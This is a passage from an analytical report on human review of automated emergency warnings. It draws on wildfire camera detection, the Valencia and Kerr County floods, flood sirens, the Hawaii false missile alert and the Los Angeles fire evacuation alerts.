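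Detecting a fire before the first emergency call is an achievement for the cameras and software. Fire personnel told Govil and colleagues that people usually report fires within 15 minutes, while two older camera systems tested in Australia took a median of 39 and 46 minutes. The most impressive figures, however, are maximums, such as Driscoll's "2.5 hours before the first 911 call." Phone calls still came first, or at the same time, for up to half of the 3,600 fires.

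None of this measures what the analysts add. The alarm is early because a camera captured the smoke and the software detected it, and review can only delay it. The analysts' contribution is the needless trips they prevent, minus the harm caused when they reject or delay alarms for real fires. Without analysts, the system would beat even more calls, but it would also send fire engines whenever the software mistook fog for smoke. And if an analyst hesitated over an alarm until a caller confirmed the fire, a comparison using the alarm's time would still count it as earlier than the call.

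### The fires nobody flagged

A missed fire produces no alarm, so an agency can't count misses from its alarm records. It needs an independent list of fires, with the time and place each one started, and has to check which ones a camera could have seen.

In Alchera's two-month evaluation in 2022, its model detected all 869 smoke events in the study, 61% of them within a minute and 87% within five. On average, it was almost three minutes faster than a human operator. But Ranadive and colleagues don't explain how they compiled the list of 869 events. If the list came from the model and people watching the same cameras, it would leave out any fire hidden behind a ridge, and the perfect score would not account for such fires.

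*Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimated how many fires California's cameras could see. Of 817 fires that started in 2024, 49.8% were within 10 kilometers of a camera and 92.8% within 32 kilometers. Both figures are upper limits, because hills, haze and darkness can block the view. The estimate also depends heavily on how far a camera can reliably detect smoke. CAL FIRE says its cameras can see 60 miles (about 97 kilometers) on a clear day, but the CICLOPE researchers put their network's detection range at about 20 kilometers.

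Fires that analysts wrongly rejected should be easier to find. CAL FIRE could check whether anyone reported a fire near each rejected alarm over the next few hours. This would give an estimate of the analysts' error rate from ordinary records. It would miss small fires that went out by themselves, but those do the least harm.

### Could another model check the alarms?

Gonçalves and colleagues trained a neural network to re-examine CICLOPE's alarms before an operator sees them. They tested it on images that had already set off the first system, which is the right way to test a second detector, and it was 99.7% accurate, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. The first system used simple rules about changes in brightness, so it made many errors that a network trained to recognize shapes and textures could correct. The network might correct far fewer errors from a modern smoke model that already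 uses shapes and textures.

General-purpose AI models are less ready for the job. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested six of them on 112 camera images with smoke and 84 without. On single images, the models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke. When they could compare each image with an earlier, smoke-free one from the same camera, they found 55% to 74% and wrongly reported smoke in at most 6% of the clear images. Part of the improvement may have come from clues in the way the images were paired. In a second test that removed those clues, an earlier image raised detection by only about six percentage points.

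Even the best of these models might reject a quarter of the real smoke images if it were the only reviewer. The clear images had also not triggered false alarms from a smoke detector, so the low false positive rate may not hold for alarms in actual use. It would be safer to use such a model to sort the queue, so that the analyst still sees every alarm but sees the most convincing ones first.

### Testing direct dispatch

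An agency could send an engine on every machine alarm and have the analyst check the image while the crew is driving. Cancellation after release works better here than for public alerts, because a dispatcher can turn a fire engine around by radio. The main drawback is that the engine may be needed elsewhere.

Whether this would be better depends mostly on the number of false alarms. The inequality from the section on arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose that the analyst passes 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, and that the review's delay costs 5% of the benefit of an early response. Review before dispatch then pays only if responding early to a real fire is worth less than this many times the cost of a needless trip:

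| Assumed mix of alarms | False alarms per real fire | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 2023 trial, if the 128 were raw alarms | 0.7 | 6 |
| Govil and colleagues' field test | 3.8 | 37 |
| One false alarm per camera per day and ten fires | 130 | 1,270 |

In the first row, most agencies would probably send an engine at once, since one uncontrolled fire can destroy a town. In the last row, crews would spend their days responding to false alarms caused by fog, and agencies would find it hard to avoid having an analyst review alerts first. CAL FIRE presumably knows which row is closest to its own experience.

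A first trial could leave dispatch as it is and record what direct dispatch would have done. It would need to log when smoke first became visible, when the alarm sounded, when the analyst opened it and when the analyst decided, along with the true cause of every alarm, including the rejected ones. From these records the agency could calculate the review delay, the rates at which the analyst rejected real fires and confirmed false alarms, and the number of needless trips avoided. It should report the longest delays as well as the average, because alarms tend to come in bursts.

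Measuring whether direct dispatch keeps fires smaller would take an experiment. Command centers could switch between direct dispatch and analyst confirmation on randomly chosen days and record how large each fire was when the crew arrived, how large it became, and whether a needless trip delayed the response to another emergency. Each method should also have its own alarm threshold, since the software can be more sensitive when an analyst checks its alerts.

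Such an experiment would be slow because few fires become large. If 5% became large when an analyst reviewed the alert first and 4% when crews were dispatched directly (invented figures), the experiment would need about 13,500 fires to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the 2025 rate of 3,600 fires a year, that would take almost four years. Comparing the size of fires when crews arrive would produce a result sooner, but it would not show how many of the fires reached earlier would have spread if crews had arrived later.

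## Flood warnings: when approval comes too late

In Valencia, Spain, in 2024 and Kerr County, Texas, in 2025, the messages telling people what to do went out after the floodwater had arrived. In both places, most of the delay had little to do with checking whether the danger was real. Floods usually leave hours to act, so a few minutes of review should do little harm.

### Valencia: an hour and a half of discussion

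On October 29, 2024, storms stayed over the same parts of eastern Spain for much of the day, according to *DANA del 29 de octubre de 2024* by AEMET, the national weather agency. A DANA is a pocket of cold air high in the atmosphere that has broken away from the main flow. More than 220 people died in Valencia province, most of them because the Poyo ravine overflowed into the towns south of the city.

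AEMET issued the weather warnings, the Júcar river authority measured the rivers, and the regional government decided whether to send an ES-Alert, Spain's cell broadcast to phones.

The timeline below draws on the river authority's own statement (Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar, 2024) and, for the weather warning, on Infotransparente (2025). Court testimony comes from two Ara articles, *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered* and *The technician who validated the DANA alert states that it had been*. The two town halls' messages come from two articles by Marco (2026), *La alcaldesa de Catarroja acredita ante la jueza que alertó del peligro* and *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*.

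| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| about 7:30 | AEMET raises its warning to red, the highest level |
| about 12:30 | The Poyo ravine rises for the first time; the river authority emails a flow of 264 cubic meters a second |
| about 17:00 | The regional emergency committee begins its meeting |
| 18:35 | Emergency staff are already considering a phone alert, as the ravine begins to overflow |
| about 18:40 | The mayor of Carlet tells residents to go to upper floors |
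| 18:43 | The river authority emails a flow of 1,686 cubic meters a second |
| 19:05 | Catarroja's town council tells people on Instagram to stay home and leave their cars |
| 20:11 | The region sends its first phone alert, which advises against travel |
| 20:57 | A second alert tells people to stay home and move higher |

The first alert went out 96 minutes after staff began to consider it. By then, Ara reports, most of the victims had already drowned. According to testimony reported by Ara, one reason for the delay was that officials postponed the alert when they saw, as mayors' calls and the first images came in, that it had to cover a larger area. They could have alerted the first area and widened the alert later, since a cell broadcast can be sent again to more masts.

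Not everyone who needed the data on the Poyo ravine saw it. The river authority's gauges report automatically, and its statement says the network lets emergency authorities follow the flow continuously. But Suárez, a regional emergencies official, testified that staff typically read only the emails. No email about the Poyo arrived in the two and a half hours before 18:43, while the ravine was filling.

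The regional government argued that the emails "did not warn of a real risk of overflow" and that its staff should not have been expected to work out the flow from a rain gauge in Chiva, farther up the catchment (Bartual Bardisa, 2024, *The Generalitat maintains that the emails sent by the CHJ*). So the river authority thought it was supplying measurements for others to interpret, while the emergency service was waiting for somebody to tell it that the measurements were dangerous.

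Communication also failed inside the emergency service, where staff learned that the ravine was overflowing but did not tell the committee. Ara reports that staff said they "were not authorized to interrupt" the meeting and that five people from the river authority had already joined it by video. With those people in the meeting, staff could easily make the mistake of assuming that the committee already knew.

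A criminal investigation is still open, and its findings so far are an investigating judge's interim views. In October 2026, the judge saw "clear indications" that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister then in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, the senior official under Pradas, could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district of the city, by doing their jobs. Advice to go upstairs could have saved lives there if it had come before 20:57, according to elDiario.es' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que Pradas y* (2026). A month later, the judge wrote that "precise" alerts had been lacking and that confinement was the wrong advice for people on ground floors and in garages, according to Marco's *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (2026). A quick alert that only told people to stay home would therefore have endangered some of them.

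The court had taken 690 statements by late October (Pellicer Terol, 2026, *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos*). The judge has extended the investigation to April 2027 (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA*).

### Kerr County: approved in one minute, sent 38 minutes later

Early on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, in a part of Texas known as Flash Flood Alley. The flood killed 117 people in the county, 37 of them children, and two more were still missing that September, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The timeline combines that review with the sheriff's testimony in Click2Houston's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025).

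| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| July 3, 1:18 p.m. | The weather service issues a flood watch |
| July 4, 1:14 a.m. | It sends a flash flood warning to phones, radio and television |
| about 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage, at 10 feet |
| 3:30 | A family on a roof asks dispatchers for rescue |
| 3:39–3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office, without success |
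| 4:03 | The weather service sends a "flash flood emergency" to phones |
| 4:22 | A volunteer fire chief in Hunt asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sheriff's sergeant approves it |
| 5:01 | The county sends it |
| 5:10 | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.5 feet |

People in the area therefore got a public alert before the flood, if they had a signal and had left alerts on. A forecaster reviewed the evidence and issued the first warning 106 minutes before the river at Hunt reached flood stage. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not go to phones, so to speed up warnings, the office had made a rule to give all of its warnings a higher grade.

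The local alert, sent through the county's own CodeRED system, came late. CodeRED calls or texts people who have signed up, and the alert told anyone near the river around Hunt to evacuate or get to higher ground. A fire chief had asked for it just after finding floodwater blocking the road in both directions, and the dispatcher replied, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor."

By the sheriff's account, approval took only one minute of the 39-minute delay, although Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, write that dispatchers were waiting for it. During those 39 minutes, the two dispatchers on duty handled 19 calls for service and 168 radio transmissions, or one call or transmission every 13 seconds. The approved alert was in the same queue as people who were drowning, and in the queue model from the section on arithmetic, the wait in a system this overloaded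 has no upper limit.

Sources disagree about when the alert was sent. City records list it at 5:02, which matches the sheriff's account, but KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding* (2025) found no record of anything sent through CodeRED before 5:34. The weather service issued a new warning for the river between Hunt and Kerrville at that same minute. CodeRED had passed on the 1:14 warning, according to city records described in The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025), so the 5:34 message may have been a relay of the new one. If KSAT is right that nothing went out earlier, the delay after approval was 71 minutes.

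Missing data delayed the weather service too. No gauge measured the South Fork of the river above Hunt, where the summer camps are, and the existing gauges sent readings only every 15 minutes, which were already six or seven minutes old when they arrived. Forecasters phoned for an eyewitness report instead, but nobody answered. At 4:03, 24 minutes after the first unanswered call in their log, they upgraded the warning based on radar and rain gauges. They probably spent some of those minutes seeking confirmation, since independent evidence usually takes time to get.

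None of the officials in charge was awake. The county judge, who heads emergency management under Texas law, was asleep at a lake house near Austin, the emergency coordinator was ill in bed, and the sheriff slept until 4:20 a.m. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) describes the coordinator as having "no delegate at the watch". In neighboring Kendall County, the coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling" and opened the emergency center at 4 a.m., according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

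On paper, authority was clearer in Kerr County than in Valencia. The county's emergency plan set out who would take over from the county judge and the emergency coordinator, with the fire marshal next in line for the coordinator's job. It also tied actions to the weather service's alerts. A flash flood warning called for "High Readiness", which could include notifying the public and evacuating low ground, so the plan called for action at 1:14. But only local officials can order an evacuation in Texas. The state may brief and support them, but cannot make them attend the briefings or check that somebody is awake.

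A faster CodeRED alert would not have helped Camp Mystic, where 28 people died, because callers from the camp were already asking for rescue at 3:57, before the fire chief requested it. The legislative committees concluded that everyone there could have walked to safety between the 1:14 warning and shortly after 3:00. The camp's co-executive director stayed up to follow the weather but at first saw no risk to the cabins, and the camp did not allow phones in them. The 38-minute delay may have led to deaths elsewhere around Hunt, though no inquiry has estimated how many.

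### Would a time limit have helped?

If the county's system had sent the alert automatically unless someone stopped it within ten minutes, the alert would have gone out at 4:32, 29 minutes earlier. This gain depends on the software sending the alert without any work by a dispatcher, because the dispatchers had no time left.

In Valencia, the same ten-minute limit, counted from 18:35, would have expired at 18:45, but no alert was ready to send because officials had not decided which area to warn or what advice to give. For a time limit to work, agencies have to write messages for each river before a flood threatens, much as operators of earthquake systems do. The late evacuation orders in the Los Angeles fires, covered in the next section, raise the same problem.

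Officials might also stop alerts too readily. Keller and Boone (2026) report in *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* that Kerr County officials were reluctant to "cry wolf" in 2025. But according to the state climatologist, only two official flash flood warnings covered Camp Mystic during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 1, 2025.

### AI forecasts and who may act on them

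Google publishes its flood forecasts on Flood Hub, a public website where both emergency officials and the public can see them. Its river model is a neural network that learns how catchments respond to rain from records of past weather and river flow. This lets it predict floods on rivers without gauges, which matters most in poorer countries.

Google researchers led by Grey Nearing tested the model in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. On rivers without gauges, the model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, the same-day estimates from the European Union's global flood system. It also predicted once-in-five-year floods about as well as the older system predicted yearly floods.

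The test was lenient about timing, counting a flood as correctly predicted if the forecast and the measured flow crossed the threshold within two days of each other. That margin is reasonable for a large river that rises for a week, but the Guadalupe at Hunt rose from 10 feet to 37.5 feet in two hours and ten minutes. Google has a separate model for urban flash floods, but a day-ahead forecast for a district would have served much the same purpose as AEMET's red warning or the Texas flood watch. Such a forecast is a reason to have someone awake and ready, but a camp could not use it to decide what hour to leave.

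A sharper forecast might still have helped in Texas. In its July 3 emails, the state mentioned one to three inches of rain, with five to seven in some spots, but more than 12 fell over the South Fork. The county's coordinator told legislators that the forecasts "were not materially different from past events that did not result in flooding." Officials in Valencia had less of this excuse because a red warning was in force from early morning. But according to Infotransparente, the forecast all day was that it would end at 18:00, about when the ravine overflowed.

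A forecast on Google's site is not an official warning. In the United States, even the government's own river forecasts need local approval. The West Gulf River Forecast Center predicts floods for an area of about 400,000 square miles but sends no alerts to the public. One of about 15 local weather offices decides whether the center's guidance justifies a warning, and a county or city then decides whether to evacuate. An AI model would be used at the forecasting stage, so a faster forecast would not speed up the later decisions.

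This arrangement has published results, at least on speed. The weather service aims to give 65 minutes of notice before a flash flood. In July 2025 it met that goal at four of Kerr County's six river gauges, gave only 26 minutes of notice at Kerrville, and had no data for the sixth.

The Kerrville figure shows that the approving forecaster is not always the cause of a delay. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for that stretch at 3:33, almost two and a half hours before the river reached flood stage there. But the weather service does not send river flood warnings to phones, television or weather radio, so no alert went to phones until the flash flood warning at 5:34. The earlier warning also forecast only moderate flooding, so it might not have prompted many people to act. The Office of Inspector General reviewed only lead times, so its figures don't include the warnings that forecasters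 considered and held back, rightly or wrongly.

### Sirens that the river sets off

A gauge-triggered siren needs no forecast. A sensor measures the water level, and a controller sounds the siren when the water passes a set height. That reading is far better evidence of a flood than a forecast is, because the water has already risen at the sensor. The lead time is how long the water takes to travel from the sensor to the people being warned.

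In July 2025 the river reached flood stage at Hunt at about 3:00 and at Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, at about 6:00. A gauge at Hunt could have given Kerrville about three hours' warning. It would have given Hunt almost none, though a siren there at 3:00 would still have sounded two hours before the CodeRED alert. Camp Mystic is about five miles above Hunt, and water had reached its guardhouse before 3:00. Protecting the camp would have required a sensor farther upstream, on a stretch that had none.

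After the flood, the company River Sentry installed 104 water-triggered sirens along the Guadalupe, mostly at private sites such as RV parks and camps. When the river flooded again on July 16, 2026, its system alerted a campground, according to Click2Houston's *River Sentry flood detection system, installed on Guadalupe River* (2026). In contrast, Kerr County's emergency coordinator decides when to sound the county's six public sirens, based on weather service reports and the gauges. About three weeks before the 2026 flood, the coordinator called the exact protocol a "work in progress".

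Automatic sirens can go off by mistake if a sensor breaks or a floating log disturbs it. They can also sound when the river is high but not dangerous, if someone has set the trigger level too low. "A lot of times when rain comes, it goes up," the sheriff said of the river. Neither Keller and Boone nor the county's officials report how many false alarms either kind of siren produces, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each of the 104 sirens sounds by mistake once in ten years, and that a dangerous flood reaches each site also once in ten years. The river would have about ten false alarms a year, but any one campground would have one in a decade, and half of its alarms would be real.

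Suppose an operator now reviews each alarm and, as in the earlier examples, passes 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, and the review reduces the alarm's value by a fifth. By the inequality from the section on arithmetic, the review is worthwhile only if a timely true alarm is worth less than about four times the harm of a false one. A missed alarm can leave everybody in a campground to drown, while a false one gets them out of bed for an hour. The case for automatic release is stronger here than for a countywide phone alert because each false alarm disturbs far fewer people.

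Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in nearby Ingram, reached the same view from experience, telling Satija and Grunau that sirens would be of little use if someone had to press a button first. Satija and Grunau also note that the coordinator is the only employee listed on the emergency office's website. A siren that depends on the coordinator can fail as the county did in 2025, when the coordinator was ill.

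The 2026 flood is a poor test of the two kinds of siren because the county had so much notice that the operator's review had little chance to cause harm. The county sent 59 phone alerts starting at 1:36 a.m. and then sounded three of its sirens, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026). (Keller and Boone found only four wireless alerts from the county; the larger figure also includes CodeRED messages.) One person died in the county, but neighboring areas had already been flooding for two days, state crews were in place, and the county judge had been woken at about 1:30. The gaps between rounds of rain also gave forecasters time to watch the rivers rise, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports.

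The accounts do not establish whether the county's sirens were warranted. A commissioner said two of the three were on the South Fork and one was in Hunt. A state representative said the camps around Hunt saw little flooding this time. The sirens may have led people to leave as the river rose, before it stopped short of where they had been. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on a definition the county had not published.

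Human operators did help in Comfort, a small town downstream. Its volunteer firefighters sounded the sirens twice, about an hour apart, because people were lingering, which a flood sensor would not have detected. It is probably best to let the gauge sound the siren without approval and let an official sound it too, either earlier or again. The official could then catch events that the gauge misses, as tornado forecasters do with their algorithms, and the gauge could still sound the siren if no official were available.

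Putting the gauges online does not replace any of this. Paul Welch, who lives by the river near Comfort, checked the new public gauge site at midnight during the 2026 flood and went to bed reassured. By the time a neighbor phoned four hours later, the river had risen 25 feet at a point four miles upstream (Mallonee, 2026, *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*).

### The false alarms nobody counted

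Both disasters are evidence that a warning system that requires approval before release can fail even when everyone is acting on accurate information. The only formal approval step took a minute, and the delays had other causes. In Valencia, the delay came from deciding which area to alert and what advice to give, and from news that did not reach the people in a meeting. In Kerr County, officials were asleep and the dispatch room was overloaded.

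That approval was very unlikely to prevent a false alarm, because the request came from a fire chief surrounded by floodwater, almost an hour after the first call from someone on a roof. When nearly every request is genuine, a second check can prevent very few false alarms.

Human approval might stop many false alarms on other nights, but these cases cannot show whether it does, because legislators and judges investigate floods in which people died. If an official in Valencia once held back an alert and the ravine did not flood, nobody opened an inquiry, and the decision was probably never recorded. To work out how many false alarms approval prevents, an agency would need a log of every proposed alert, including those that officials refused or let lapse, with the river's later height for each. It would need to include both disasters and quiet nights, because disasters alone would make approval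 look useless and quiet nights alone would hide the harm done by delay.

Kerr County's records contain one case in which a check stopped a false report, though the report concerned casualties. During the 2026 flood, the sheriff's office was about to issue a press release when someone reported two more bodies. The sheriff withheld that news until officers had searched, which took about four hours and turned up nothing. The delay put nobody in danger because nobody needed the announcement to get to safety.

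## Evacuation orders and the send button: Hawaii and Los Angeles

After officials assess a danger, someone still has to choose a message, mark an area on a map and press send. In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee sent a false missile alert statewide. In January 2025, Los Angeles County did not order western Altadena to evacuate until 3:25 a.m., as a wildfire approached. A day and a half later, an evacuation message the county meant for people near a different fire reached about 10 million people.

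### Hawaii: a drill that one officer believed

The alert in Hawaii began with a phone call in a drill, not with a sensor or algorithm. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the findings of the FCC's investigation. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had spent months practicing for a missile attack. In each drill, a colleague phoned the warning officers, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and the officers sent a test alert that went only to FEMA's gateway. The agency often ran these drills without notice to make them realistic.

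On January 13, the night supervisor ran a drill just after the 8 a.m. shift change, because responding then would be hard. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing night staff, and so wasn't there to oversee it. The recorded call began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used the script of a real alert, including the words "this is not a drill".

Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". This officer picked the live alert from a menu that listed live and test versions together, and clicked "yes" at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

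| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| 8:05 | The drill begins |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops the repeats |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
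| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:30 | They call FEMA |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it |

The officer refused to talk to the investigators, so in January 2018 Wiley could not rule out an accidental click. In its final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the FCC accepted that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real." A confirmation box can stop someone who clicked the wrong menu item, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will answer "yes".

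### Thirty-six minutes with the right answer

The agency knew by 8:09 that its alert was false, but the correction went out 36 minutes later, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had never planned for what to do if it sent a false alert. Staff phoned county agencies and broadcasters one by one while calls from the public jammed their lines. The governor repeated the agency's message on Twitter only at 8:24 and attributed the delay to forgetting the password.

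Most of the delay came in the 18 minutes before anyone met to discuss a correction and the 14 minutes between logging in and sending it. A correction written in advance could have removed most of both delays. FEMA was not the main obstacle, since staff reached it on the second try and everyone on the call agreed on which category of message to use 45 seconds later. By comparison, the Japan Meteorological Agency took eight minutes to withdraw its magnitude 9.9 earthquake warning, although nobody had done that before.

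### What each fix guards against

The agency changed several things within weeks, and each addresses a different part of the failure:

| Fix | What it guards against | Likely effect in Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers validate every alert and test | One person's slip or misunderstanding | Would probably have stopped the alert |
| Separate test and live screens | Sending a live alert by accident | Little, if the officer meant to send it |
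| A correction ready to send | A slow correction | Could have saved about half an hour |
| Supervisors learn of every drill in advance | Drills that nobody oversees | A supervisor could have stepped in |

Separate screens for tests and real alerts may still prevent another false alert. Wiley found that Hawaii's officers used the same login, interface and confirmation question for both, and that the software did not show them the text again before they sent it. Other agencies commonly use a separate login or application for live alerts, and some software marks test screens with colors or watermarks. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FCC also recommended practicing in FEMA's closed test laboratory, where a mistake can't reach the public.

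Test messages can reach real recipients even when no operator mistakes a test for a live alert. On August 20, 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency mistakenly sent several test emails to local governments and news organizations over seven minutes while working on a system update. Test and live systems must be separated in the network as well as on the display, because a differently colored screen would not prevent this kind of error.

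The easiest fix was to change the drill script. Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the FCC advised agencies to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills. Dropping the phrase removes the cause of the misunderstanding, which a second officer can only catch after it happens.

### Los Angeles: the message that lost its map

At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation message meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the western San Fernando Valley. It went to nearly 10 million residents and some people in neighboring counties, according to the county's emergency director, quoted in *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* (Kofsky, 2025). Two much larger fires had been burning for two days, so many of those people had good reason to believe the message.

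Staff had marked the right area, but its outline never reached the federal channel for phone alerts, according to a congressional inquiry summarized in the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). The software then treated the whole county as the target without warning the operator that the outline was missing. Genasys, which makes the software, thinks a network disruption was to blame.

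That explanation is unproven. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that Genasys had traced the fault to the second version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. The company therefore couldn't be sure it had fixed the fault, so it added a prompt that, whatever the cause, tells the operator when a message is about to go to the whole county.

The software could instead refuse to send any message without an outline. In the Kenneth Fire this would have prevented the false alert, but people near the fire would have received no message until somebody noticed that it hadn't been sent. It would be better if the software told the operator that it had refused. The prompt is close to that, since it leaves the choice to an operator who can mark the area again.

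The county cancelled the message in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected one about 20 minutes later. That was faster than Hawaii's correction, but still slow for a message of a sentence or two. The original alert also made things worse by being vague about where the fire was. If it had named the neighborhood, someone 50 kilometers away could have seen at once that it wasn't for them, even though the targeting had failed.

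For days afterwards, some phones received old alerts again. The county initially blamed phone masts that had lost power and come back on, but the congressional inquiry rejected this and instead blamed overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts set to last too long. The county now puts the date and time in its messages so that people can at least recognize an old one.

From January 10 to 30, California's state warning center sent the county's phone alerts instead. County staff chose the area and drafted the text, and the state sent the message once they had confirmed the details. The county then resumed sending its own alerts.

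### Western Altadena: eight hours after the first order

The Eaton Fire killed 19 people, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena. Most of the timeline below comes from Los Angeles County's extracts of a review it commissioned from the consulting firm McChrystal Group. The start time is from FSRI's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025), and the last entry is from the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026).

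| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| January 7, 6:18 p.m. | The fire starts |
| 6:45 p.m. | High wind grounds all aircraft |
| 7:26 p.m. | Commanders request the first evacuation orders, none of them west of Lake Avenue |
| January 8, 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 1:12–3:00 a.m. | The emergency office receives no requests for Eaton Fire messages |
| 2:18 a.m. | A crew reports by radio that the fire is moving west along the foothills |
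| about 3:00 a.m. | Commanders request orders for areas west of Lake Avenue |
| 3:25 a.m. | The emergency office sends them |
| about 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Five months after the fire, Toohey and Jarvie of the Los Angeles Times described two possible explanations: a human error in the chain of command or a technical error in sending the alerts. The county's records suggest human error. Nobody had asked the emergency office to warn these neighborhoods, so there was no alert that a technical error could have stopped.

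Whether the order was late depends on the deadline used to judge it. Citygate Associates, a consulting firm that investigated for the fire department, concluded that commanders did not delay, because the order came almost two hours before the main front. But it came two and a half hours after a building west of Lake Avenue had caught fire. Citygate thinks downed power lines probably caused the western fires reported before 1 a.m., according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds 'no failure' by officials*. By 2 a.m., though, crews were reporting embers deeper in Altadena. Judging the order by the front's arrival is lenient, because embers can burn down a house long before then.

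The state-commissioned report that FSRI describes found that the fire was heading toward western Altadena earlier than officials had said. Citygate replied in effect that maps of the fire don't show it directly affecting the western neighborhoods before midnight. Both could be true, but the fire's direction is the better guide for an evacuation, because people need time to leave before the fire arrives. It also matters that Citygate was judging the decisions of the fire department that commissioned it.

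One disputed call could have changed the timeline by hours. The original county review said that fire staff in Altadena recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders cover the foothills as far west as La Cañada. Their commanders did not remember the suggestion. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), a correction to that review, dates the call to 11:23 p.m. and adds two text messages sent just after it. The texts named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. The fire department takes this to confirm that the call was about the nearby city of Sierra Madre. McChrystal Group says only that the texts do not confirm the staff's account. That is the safer reading, because nobody recorded the call.

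### What the reviews blamed

McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found "no single point of failure" in the county's response. The causes that the congressional and county reviews identified for the two failures hardly overlap:

| | Kenneth Fire message | Western Altadena |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Lost the target area and didn't warn the operator | Agencies used separate systems that didn't share information |
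| Procedure | Vague wording, with no time or precise place | Contradictory rules on who could order an evacuation |
| Staffing | No finding | Too few emergency staff, and an experienced one away for training |

The county had switched to new alerting software two months earlier, and only four people had been trained on it when the fires began, according to the Associated Press's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). However, Los Angeles County (2025) notes in its summary that the review found the switch "did not appear to cause significant issues".

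Lack of information was probably the larger problem. Citygate wrote that, with the aircraft grounded, commanders were "blind" to the fire's movements. They believed they had already warned everyone at risk, and the emergency office had no reason to question why it was getting no new requests. The evacuation researcher Thomas Cova, quoted by FireRescue1, accepts that conditions were dire but does not think they excuse unclear policies. He also thinks the county review never explained what held up the alerts. More answers may come from reviews by the state auditor and the governor's office and from an investigation by the attorney general, all of which Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists as still open.

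### Zones on a map

Los Angeles County bought its zone-mapping software after the Woolsey Fire of 2018. Planners divide the county into named zones before any fire, using major streets as boundaries where they can. A commander in the field can request an evacuation by naming a zone over the radio, and an operator selects the same zone in the alerting software. Staff previously had to draw each area by hand and move files between systems, which the county calls slow and prone to error.

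Zone boundaries can also be misleading. Lake Avenue was a convenient edge for the zones, but embers could cross it. To deal with this, the county now issues an evacuation warning to every adjacent zone whenever commanders order one zone to evacuate. The warning tells people to get ready and advises those who need more time to leave early.

The eastern side of Altadena was under evacuation orders within about an hour of the fire's start. If the rule had existed then, the zones just across Lake Avenue would probably have received a warning about eight hours before their evacuation order. Zones farther west would not have received one until the zones next to them were ordered to evacuate.

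The rule also warns more people whom the fire never reaches. On an imaginary grid of square zones, an evacuation order for one zone puts the eight surrounding zones under warning. An order for a square block of nine zones puts 16 others under warning, and an order for a block of 25 adds 24. The rule therefore produces the most warnings per evacuated zone when fires are small, and small fires are also the most likely to go out before they spread.

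### Simulations and trigger lines

A fire-spread simulation uses vegetation, slope and wind to estimate how fast a fire will travel from one small patch of ground to the next. GovTech reports that in California, software runs a simulation automatically once an analyst confirms a fire on camera, and staff run others themselves.

The same calculation can run backwards from a neighborhood to find every place from which a fire would reach it within, say, two hours. The edge of that area is a trigger line. Planners usually match it to something people can recognize, such as a ridge or a road, and agree in advance that the neighborhood should leave when fire crosses it.

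The line has to be far enough away to allow for the evacuation and for sending the order:

distance = speed of the fire × (time to leave + time to decide and send)

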